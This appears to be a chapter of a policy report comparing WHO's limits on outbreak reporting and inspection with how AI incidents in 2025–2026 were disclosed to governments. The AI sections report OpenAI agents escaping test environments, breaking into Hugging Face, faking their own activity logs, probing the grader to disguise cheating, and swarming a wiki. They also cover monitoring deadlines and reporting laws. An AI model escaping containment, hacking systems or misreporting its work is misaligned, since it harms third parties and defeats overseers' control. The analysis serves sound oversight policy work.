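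With enough such records, researchers could check whether countries that suffered travel bans took longer to report their next outbreak than similar countries without bans. They could also see whether a new laboratory shortened the time to discovery, the time from discovery to notification, or both. Governments would have to agree to publish dates that might embarrass them, so the first to volunteer would probably be those that already report well.

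## Disputes over sovereignty and the limits of WHO's authority

WHO has few means of checking what a government tells it about an outbreak. On 2 October 2026 a worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died after being admitted to hospital with severe pneumonia. WHO learned of the death from media reports, according to WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), and sent Russia questions the next day. *WHO Asks Russia For More Information About Death Of Plague Unit* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Russia took more than three days to answer, although the IHR require a first reply within 24 hours. Russia replied that the region had no recent cases of plague. Tedros said WHO was "not able to conduct a full risk assessment".

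By 10 October Russian officials had reported more than 5,500 tests with no sign of a dangerous pathogen, but WHO still did not know what had killed the woman, according to AsiaOne's *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026). None of this shows that Russia hid anything. Her contacts stayed healthy, and the rumour of a second case came from two tabloids. But WHO could not send investigators without Russia's consent.

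Arguments about sovereignty often run together three powers that the rules treat very differently.

| Power | Who decides | What the affected state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating inside a country | The country's government | Refuse |
| Declaring an international emergency | WHO's Director-General | Object, but not veto |
| Ordering lockdowns, vaccination or border controls | Each government | Ignore WHO's advice |

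### Who may look inside a country

WHO can offer to help a state assess an outbreak, including by visiting, but the state can refuse. Phelan and Gostin point out that even when another international organisation has passed on a report, WHO must first verify it with the state concerned.

The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 shows the limits of WHO's authority in practice. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to help identify the animal source of the virus and how it reached people. Two WHO experts went to China that July to negotiate the terms. Under the agreement, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, an international team would review and build on them, and China and WHO would agree on who joined the team. The final team had 17 international and 17 Chinese members.

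WHO's international team reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the authorities closed and disinfected the Huanan market, where many of the first patients had worked or shopped. The team stayed four weeks, two of them in quarantine. When they asked for the raw records of 174 patients from December 2019, they received mostly summaries. In a joint report, they and the Chinese scientists called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" and an introduction through frozen imports "possible". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not think the assessment "was extensive enough", according to Fortune (2021), and more than a dozen governments criticised it.

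In July 2021 he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China refused within a week. A deputy health minister argued that the first phase had already dealt with the laboratory theory and that the search should move to other countries.

WHO then set up a standing panel of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). It had no more right to enter China than the earlier team, and it depended on whatever data became available. Chinese researchers had taken swabs at the market in early 2020, but outside scientists got access to genetic data from them only in 2023. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* describes the data as further evidence that susceptible animals had been at the market, though not proof of where the virus came from.

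SAGO published its assessment on 27 June 2025. It concluded that most of the available evidence supports an animal origin, according to *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025). One member had resigned and three had asked the panel to remove their names, Global News reports. The other 23 wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, that the origin can't be known for certain until their requests for information are met or more data become available.

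Tedros said China had still not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, as quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Other governments had withheld intelligence reports that WHO had requested. China's health commission rejected part of the WHO panel's assessment and blamed "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). WHO maintains that all hypotheses about the virus's origin remain open.

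A right of inspection might not have settled the question, because by 2021 the animals were gone and inspectors can read only the records a laboratory has kept. Inspection would have been much more useful in the first week of January 2020. *From Words to Laws* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that even with the new treaty, governments have not decided how to balance a power to investigate against encouraging states to share information. The two conflict because a government that expects a report to bring inspectors has one more reason to delay it. But a body that can enter only by invitation has to stay on good terms with its host, so it will tend to look deferential even when it is doing its best.

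#### Taiwan

China's claim to sovereignty also limits what WHO can do outside the territory Beijing governs. WHO's members gave China's seat to Beijing in 1972, so Taiwan, with about 23 million people, is not a member. Taiwan attended the Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its relations with Beijing were better. The invitations stopped in 2017, after Taiwanese voters elected a president Beijing distrusted.

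During SARS, WHO sent experts to Taiwan only in May 2003, about seven weeks after the first cases there. The better-known complaint is about a message that Taiwan's health authorities sent WHO on 31 December 2019. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that Jim O'Neill, then the US deputy health secretary, accused WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan. The message asked about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan and mentioned that patients had been isolated, which Taiwan regards as a clear hint that the disease was spreading between people. WHO says the message was a request for information. The accusation is probably overstated, since WHO heard of the same cases that day from other sources. The case for including Taiwan doesn't depend on the accusation, because Taiwan is a busy travel hub with good laboratories and excluding it leaves a gap in the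 warning system.

### Who may declare an emergency

States have given up some control over when an outbreak is declared an international emergency. If WHO's Director-General thinks an outbreak is an emergency and the government concerned disagrees, the two have 48 hours to agree. After that, the Director-General decides and is not bound by the expert committee's advice.

In July 2022, nine members of WHO's emergency committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. Many specialists thought the decision was right, but critics are understandably uneasy that one official, whom no public elected, has so much discretion over a declaration that can badly hurt a country's tourism.

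Governments probably accepted this power because a declaration does not require anyone to close anything, and because it helps every state except, sometimes, the one with the outbreak.

### The fear that WHO could order lockdowns

The Pandemic Agreement does not give WHO the power to impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, although opponents in many countries claimed during the treaty talks that it would. WHO's recommendations are still only advice, and the agreement rules out such orders by denying WHO's staff, including the Director-General, "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies.

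The claim had some basis in published documents. The IHR list the kinds of advice WHO may give, including requiring vaccination and refusing entry to travellers, and out of context this looks like a list of powers. More importantly, among the 300-odd amendments that governments proposed in 2022, one would have deleted "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations, and another would have had states "undertake to follow" them. WHO's *proposed amendments and technical recommendations* (2023) sets out the proposals beside the advice of an expert review committee. Governments adopted neither change, so critics had some grounds for warning about the draft in early 2023, but not for repeating the warning about the final text.

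Governments' responses to COVID-19 also suggest that WHO was not giving orders. WHO advised against travel restrictions in January 2020, but nearly every government imposed them. Sweden kept its primary schools and most restaurants open that spring without breaking any WHO rule. In the United States, state and local authorities ordered businesses to close, although the federal government has blamed "WHO-driven restrictions" for ruining small businesses, in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*. WHO did have influence. A mission it led to China in February 2020 warmly praised the Chinese lockdown, and that praise may have made lockdowns easier to defend elsewhere. But governments can reject WHO's advice, and their voters can hold them responsible for following it.

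#### Objections that deserve an answer

The opt-out procedure weakens democratic control. In *Updated International Health Regulations More Important Than Pandemic Accord* (Cullinan, 2023), Daniel Warner of a Geneva research centre recommends amending the IHR partly because the changes would not need approval from the US Senate, which was unlikely to pass a treaty. Someone who thinks legislators should vote on international obligations would object to avoiding a Senate vote.

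The way the Assembly adopted the 2024 amendments made this worse. The IHR require the Director-General to send states the text of any proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly considers it, but governments settled the final wording on the last day of the session. WHO says it had circulated the original proposals in 2022, which satisfies the rule on a generous reading. Parliaments still had no time to examine the final text before the vote, though they had ten months afterwards to press their governments to reject it.

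It is also fair to argue about cost. The United States gave WHO more than $1.2 billion in 2022 and 2023, about 18 per cent of the agency's budget, while China gave just over $156 million, according to Polskie Radio. American officials call this unfair, but most of the American money was voluntary, so Washington could have cut most of it without leaving WHO.

Other duties are so vague that nobody can tell what would violate them. The 2024 amendments require states to be able to address "misinformation and disinformation" during outbreaks, but define neither term. One government might respond by correcting false rumours, while another could cite the same phrase when it arrests a doctor for talking about an outbreak. The IHR also require respect for human rights, but give WHO no way to enforce this.

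### Rejecting the amendments and leaving WHO

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the amendments were vague, had lacked proper public input and would let WHO intrude on domestic decisions. They also said, wrongly, that the amendments would compel countries to adopt digital health documents; the text allows paper ones. Kennedy also warned of censorship. Italy rejected the amendments the same week.

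By then the United States was already leaving WHO. Donald Trump had first given notice in 2020, and Joe Biden had withdrawn it in January 2021. Trump signed a new order on 20 January 2025, and on 22 January 2026 the government announced that the withdrawal was complete. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from the political influence of member states. The complaint about independence is hard to reconcile with the complaint about sovereignty. Stronger powers would have let WHO be firmer with China in 2020, but they would also have applied to the United States.

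WHO does not accept that the United States has left. When the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that it had paid its dues. It has not paid them for 2024 or 2025, and published figures for the debt range from $260 million to $280 million. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the State Department refused to pay before the exit. WHO's executive board avoided the question in February 2026. Israel was the only one of its 34 members to comment on the American withdrawal, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). Although the United States says it is no longer a member, WHO's members agreed in May to suspend its vote from May 2027 if the debt remains, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights,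 Retains Iran’s*.

The legal basis for Argentina's withdrawal is even less clear, because WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause and Argentina had reserved no right to leave. President Javier Milei's government announced the decision in February 2025, citing deep differences over the handling of the pandemic and a refusal to let an international body interfere with Argentina's sovereignty. It blamed WHO for advice connected with the country's very long lockdown, which an earlier Argentine government had ordered.

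According to Think Global Health, WHO's executive board went against its own legal advice when it proposed that the Assembly treat Argentina's exit as effective from 17 March 2026. On 22 May the Assembly instead noted Argentina's letter and resolved that no further action was desirable for now. *Making Argentina Less Safe* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) calls this a formal acknowledgement, while *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) calls it a refusal to recognise the exit. The text was a compromise that allows either description.

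The ambiguity over whether a state can leave WHO is useful because it makes returning easier. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, WHO listed them as inactive members. They came back a few years later, paid a fraction of their arrears, and did not have to join again.

Leaving WHO doesn't clearly end a state's duties under the IHR. Phelan and Gostin find that the regulations provide an exit only for parties that were never WHO members, which must give six months' notice. On that reading, the United States is still bound by the version it accepted before 2024, including the duty to notify, though whether it would comply with that duty hasn't been tested.

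#### The effect on money and information

WHO cut its base budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It also reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34 and, according to 林, lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. The American withdrawal was one cause, but other donors had also cut their contributions. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The United States had been giving roughly $600 million a year. 林 reports that 17 months after China's promise there was no public record of any payment.

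Argentina has chosen to stay in PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, which has its own budget and membership. But in September 2026, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) described an American plan to end US support for PAHO as well.

The effect on information is harder to measure. The United States has withdrawn all its personnel from WHO and wants to replace the connection with bilateral agreements. Lawrence Gostin told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to sign more than a couple of dozen. Even 24 agreements would cover only about an eighth of the parties to the IHR. More than a dozen African countries had agreed to American health deals by early 2026, some of which linked aid to sharing outbreak data or samples, so Gostin was too pessimistic in doubting that African countries would sign. But China, where American officials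 would most want an early warning, is unlikely to sign an agreement.

A country outside WHO still benefits from much of what WHO publishes, and other states can report what a departed member does not. Rev's *WHO Briefing on Hantavirus Outbreak* records that Britain notified WHO in May 2026 of severe respiratory illness on a cruise ship that had sailed from Argentina. Eight people had fallen ill with confirmed or suspected hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection, and three had died. The notification channel worked, but the case does not show whether Argentina would promptly report an outbreak on its own soil.

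### A fixed limit or a price

One reading of this history is that sovereignty limits WHO's authority, because states will accept duties to report and advice they can ignore but will never let outsiders in against their will. This fits well with the evidence that states refused to give WHO inspection powers after SARS and again after COVID-19, and that the United States withdrew from WHO even though WHO could not compel it to do anything.

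Alternatively, states may accept intrusion when they gain enough from it. Arms control offers better evidence for this than health does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Almost every state has joined, including the United States, China and Russia, so great powers do sometimes agree to inspections they cannot refuse.

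States agreed because each wanted assurance that its rivals had no chemical weapons, and because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined. They also agreed before anyone knew who would be accused.

Still, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, even if the treaty requires it. By contrast, inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections at declared chemical sites. States seem much more willing to accept scheduled inspections that apply to everyone than inspections prompted by an accusation.

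Nuclear inspections show a similar mix. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspectors in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building weapons. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement allowing visits at 24 hours' notice or less, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. But when the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from the obligations that the treaty's other members accept. How much intrusion a state accepts may depend as much on its power as on the benefits it receives.

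Health fits the second reading better than it first appears to. Congo lets WHO teams in because it needs their help. China admitted investigators to Guangdong in 2003 the day after WHO advised travellers to stay away. Indonesia invoked sovereignty over its virus samples as a bargaining position, and agreed to share them under new terms. Governments even gave the Director-General the power to raise an alarm over their objections, because each wants to hear about outbreaks elsewhere.

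Nobody has offered governments a good reason to admit inspectors after a suspected accident. By then the state concerned has much to lose and almost nothing to gain, while the reverse is true for everyone else. Routine visits to high-risk laboratories in every country, agreed in advance and tied to money or access to vaccines, would be a fairer test of whether WHO's authority really has a ceiling. If governments rejected even that, the case for pessimism would be much stronger. The present American government, which also refuses global rules on AI, would very likely reject such visits, but a later one might not. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, and governments changed several times in that period.

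## The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and who was told about them

AI has already had warning shots, at least in the broad sense. In July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) uses the same phrase. Nobody died, and few people outside the industry lost anything. But an outbreak also looks small in its first weeks, and how governments can respond depends on who learns of it and when.

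### Anthropic's two warnings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an earlier incident in November 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It noticed the attacks in mid-September and over the next ten days banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities, though it did not say which authorities or in which countries. The public learned of the attacks about two months after Anthropic did.

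Security researchers complained that the report gave little evidence they could check, and Anthropic soon corrected a sentence that overstated the speed of the attack. That December, Anthropic researcher Logan Graham testified before two US House subcommittees.

Anthropic's next warning, in April 2026, was a demonstration of capability. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier models that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some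 requests to a weaker model.

In both cases outsiders knew little beyond what Anthropic chose to tell them. The company deserves some credit for telling them anything, since it could have banned the hackers' accounts and kept quiet.

### How news of the Hugging Face breach travelled

The July incident happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

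| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to a hacking test, which staff allow to continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and rebuild it | OpenAI's security leaders, and the maker of the software |
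| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, having reported it to law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility | The public |
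| 28 July | OpenAI corrects its first statement and adds four accounts on other services | The public; OpenAI says it is notifying the services' owners |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish long reports | The public |

Eight weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and OpenAI's public statement. For most of that time, someone at the company knew part of what had happened. The security leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another, although another team had seen signs of this in May. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such missed signals. Warnings about Ebola from WHO's field staff were similarly missed in 2014.

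Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI would probably have discovered its part in the breach even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July while investigating the separate alert. It is less clear whether the public would have heard, though OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it learned of its role and told the public the next day.

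#### The first explanation was partly wrong

OpenAI's statement of 21 July described one of the two models as "pre-release" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later the company said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It had also said that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. In August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that had examined the agents' records, gave a different motive (Forlini, 2026). They said the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. According to OpenAI, this effort was wasted because its version of the test did not check for what the agents were trying to hide.

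Early accounts of outbreaks can be wrong too. In February 2003 China's disease-control centre blamed SARS on chlamydia. A prompt warning that named the wrong cause would still have been better for other countries than silence, and OpenAI's first statement was likewise better than no statement.

#### What remains unknown

The public record contains little about governments. Hugging Face had told law enforcement agencies by 16 July but did not name them. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment.

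OpenAI's July statement doesn't mention notifying any authority. In describing the company's initial response, the technical report lists lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no regulator or police force. OpenAI may well have told officials privately. It's also unclear whether American officials passed anything on to other governments, many of which have citizens and companies that use Hugging Face.

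The outside review cannot fill these gaps. METR and Redwood Research had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and took no payment. They focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. The best evidence on who inside OpenAI knew what, and when, is therefore still OpenAI's own account.

### What came out in September

On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

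Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed the matter only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, a denial that does not cover the executives. The company has not said when it learned of the posts.

OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. It said it was "past time" to define one and that it was working with dozens of regulators around the world, Gizmodo reports. This defence is partly fair, because a company deciding alone has to guess which oddities others would want to know about. But an uninvited swarm on someone else's website is a clear case for disclosure, and only ten days earlier OpenAI had conceded that some early signals before the July breach could have prompted a quicker response.

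Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while collecting information from US government websites. It warned the agencies involved, including the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents do not seem to have obtained anything secret. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

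Hours after that disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to another escape, on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment.

Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta admitted, in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some of its training by 2 September.

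Estimates of the total number of incidents differ enormously. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Both numbers could be right, since METR's covers documented cases and the other presumably includes many brief episodes that automatic monitors flagged in company records.

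Outsiders went public before OpenAI in two of its three main disclosures. Hugging Face announced the July breach first, and researchers and journalists exposed the wiki posts. WHO similarly learned about Wuhan through leaks and mailing lists before China reported it. But an agent misbehaving inside a company's network may leave no trace that outsiders can see, whereas a hospital full of patients is hard to hide. The chance of exposure, *q* in the earlier model of what a government weighs, is therefore probably much lower for AI incidents that stay inside a company's network.

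### What governments did

American state officials acted fastest. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 4 August the attorneys general of 15 states had ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach. Later that month Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. These inquiries may establish more about who knew what than anything OpenAI has published, because a subpoena can demand information the company might not volunteer.

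Congress did less. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the New York Times' reporting on the bills. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a requirement for safety testing in April, on the day that Anthropic announced its concerns about Mythos. Five months later it had not advanced. After the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a means of shutting AI systems down, but he could not attract enough support. The chairman of the House committee responsible did not expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027.

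President Donald Trump was openly hostile to new restrictions. He has called the risks of AI a hoax, and in September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In June he had signed an order asking companies to let the government evaluate their products before a wider release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). The order is voluntary, and it would not have covered the model most responsible for the July breach anyway, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The testing bill has a similar weakness, because the models escaped during a safety test, and a law that required more tests without saying how to contain them would not have prevented that.

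Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, although Trump would still have to sign it.

The EU already had an AI Act, but it largely exempts research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether it covered the July breach. The EU's panel of 60 scientific advisers on frontier models had been appointed only in June, and the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, met senior officials on 4 September to prepare a speech, and AI dominated the discussion. By the end of the month the commissioners had not decided whether to propose tougher rules, partly because they feared nobody else would follow.

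### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed its practices much sooner than any legislature changed the law. On 25 July it stopped all work on the research model that had led the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also suspended some other training for two weeks. OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, tightened the isolation of its test environments, and expanded the automatic monitoring of what its models write while they reason.

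OpenAI's new monitoring has deadlines, like a small, private version of the IHR. The company aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, someone is on call at all hours, and if staff cannot rule out real danger within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also planned clearer rules on who decides when to tell affected parties. In September it introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour, along with reports of six further cases.

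These are sensible changes, but the escape of 20 September came after many of them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the earlier security upgrades as insufficient. A company can also drop its own rules at any time. Nobody outside OpenAI can hold it to a 30-minute deadline or check whether it met one.

### Beside SARS

| | SARS, 2002–2003 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Espionage campaign, 2025 |
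|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 774 | None reported | None reported |
| Visible harm | Sick hospital staff, empty flights, at least $11 billion in losses | Stolen credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Break-ins at a few organisations |
| Borders crossed | From China to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere | An American developer, and a victim with users worldwide | Attackers apparently in China, targets in several countries |
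| Clarity of cause | Unknown for weeks | Public five days after the victim's announcement | Anthropic's attribution, hard for outsiders to check |
| Who held the facts | Hospitals and officials in Guangdong | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the attackers |

The AI incidents are not comparable to the outbreaks in deaths or visible harm. During SARS, people in Toronto and Hong Kong wore masks and stayed at home, whereas hardly anyone outside the software business had to change their behavior because of the July breach. The breach was closer to a near miss, since the same agents could have done serious damage in a hospital's network.

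The July breach had only one advantage over SARS as a basis for new rules, which was that its cause was clearer. OpenAI accepted the blame within days, whereas people who doubt that AI incidents will lead to treaties expect developers, users and hackers to blame one another. But OpenAI could accept it because it had the records, and it chose to publish what they showed. If criminals had run the attack with a model that anyone can download, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

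The last row matters most for a warning system. Chinese officials withheld what they knew about SARS, but because they were officials, WHO could question their government. With AI, a company's employees are usually the first to know. Their government may know no more than the public does, and so have nothing to pass on.

### Too little law, or too little time

Those who think warning shots change little can reasonably point to 2026. A leading developer lost control of its models, which attacked another company. The developer called this a warning for the world, and then it happened again. The bills stalled, and the most powerful government concerned dismissed the danger. These events would give Nate Soares a very clear second example to set beside gain-of-function research.

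But a few months is a very short time. Governments took almost two years after the end of SARS to adopt the new IHR, and another two to bring them into force. At that pace, they would adopt an AI rule inspired by the July breach around the middle of 2028. The United States will have a new Congress long before then, and the state investigations have barely started.

This is a good argument against declaring failure, but it leaves out how early the response to SARS began. The World Health Assembly set up a group to negotiate the revision eleven weeks after WHO's first global alert, and governments finished two conventions about five months after Chernobyl. More than four months have passed since OpenAI's announcement. The United States and China have agreed to share information about AI dangers, but that isn't a mandate to write binding rules.

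So the two-year comparison makes AI regulation look better than it should, even allowing for the head start that WHO's earlier drafting gave governments. It is too early to judge national law in the United States, but the early signs for international rules are poor. They would look much better if governments opened negotiations with a deadline in 2027, even on something as modest as telling one another when a model escapes.

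## What a duty to report AI incidents across borders would need

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on the most capable models. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, decided that its law did not require a report. An international duty to report would depend on laws like these, because governments can only report incidents they know about. Some of these laws set deadlines almost as short as those for reporting disease outbreaks, but they define reportable events much more narrowly.

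### What existing laws require

In July 2025 only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed laws of their own.

The EU's AI Act tells providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

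- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from a legal research institute, notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a hack that steals data and breaks nothing might not count. The Commission tried to fix this by including serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines. The code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act, also includes them, but neither text binds a court. The code also sets deadlines for a first report, which are two days for disrupted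 infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
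- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last category excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. New York and Illinois use the same four categories but set shorter deadlines.

| Law | Where reports go | Usual deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
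| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new state digital office | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The date for Illinois comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 for large developers' duties. Illinois's 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).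 That leaves less room for delay than starting the deadline after an investigation ends.

The United States still has no federal duty to report AI incidents. A bill introduced in the House in June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### How the July breach slipped through

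A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* whether the breach had to be reported under the state laws. Nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deception could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but had no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also doubted that a breach with limited losses showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

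The outside review in August found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that there was deception. But Mission Local reports that an official from California's emergency office had already told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* slightly overstates the exclusion in SB 53 when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law excludes deception that a test was meant to elicit, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill. The requirement to show a higher catastrophic risk was a bigger obstacle to applying the law.

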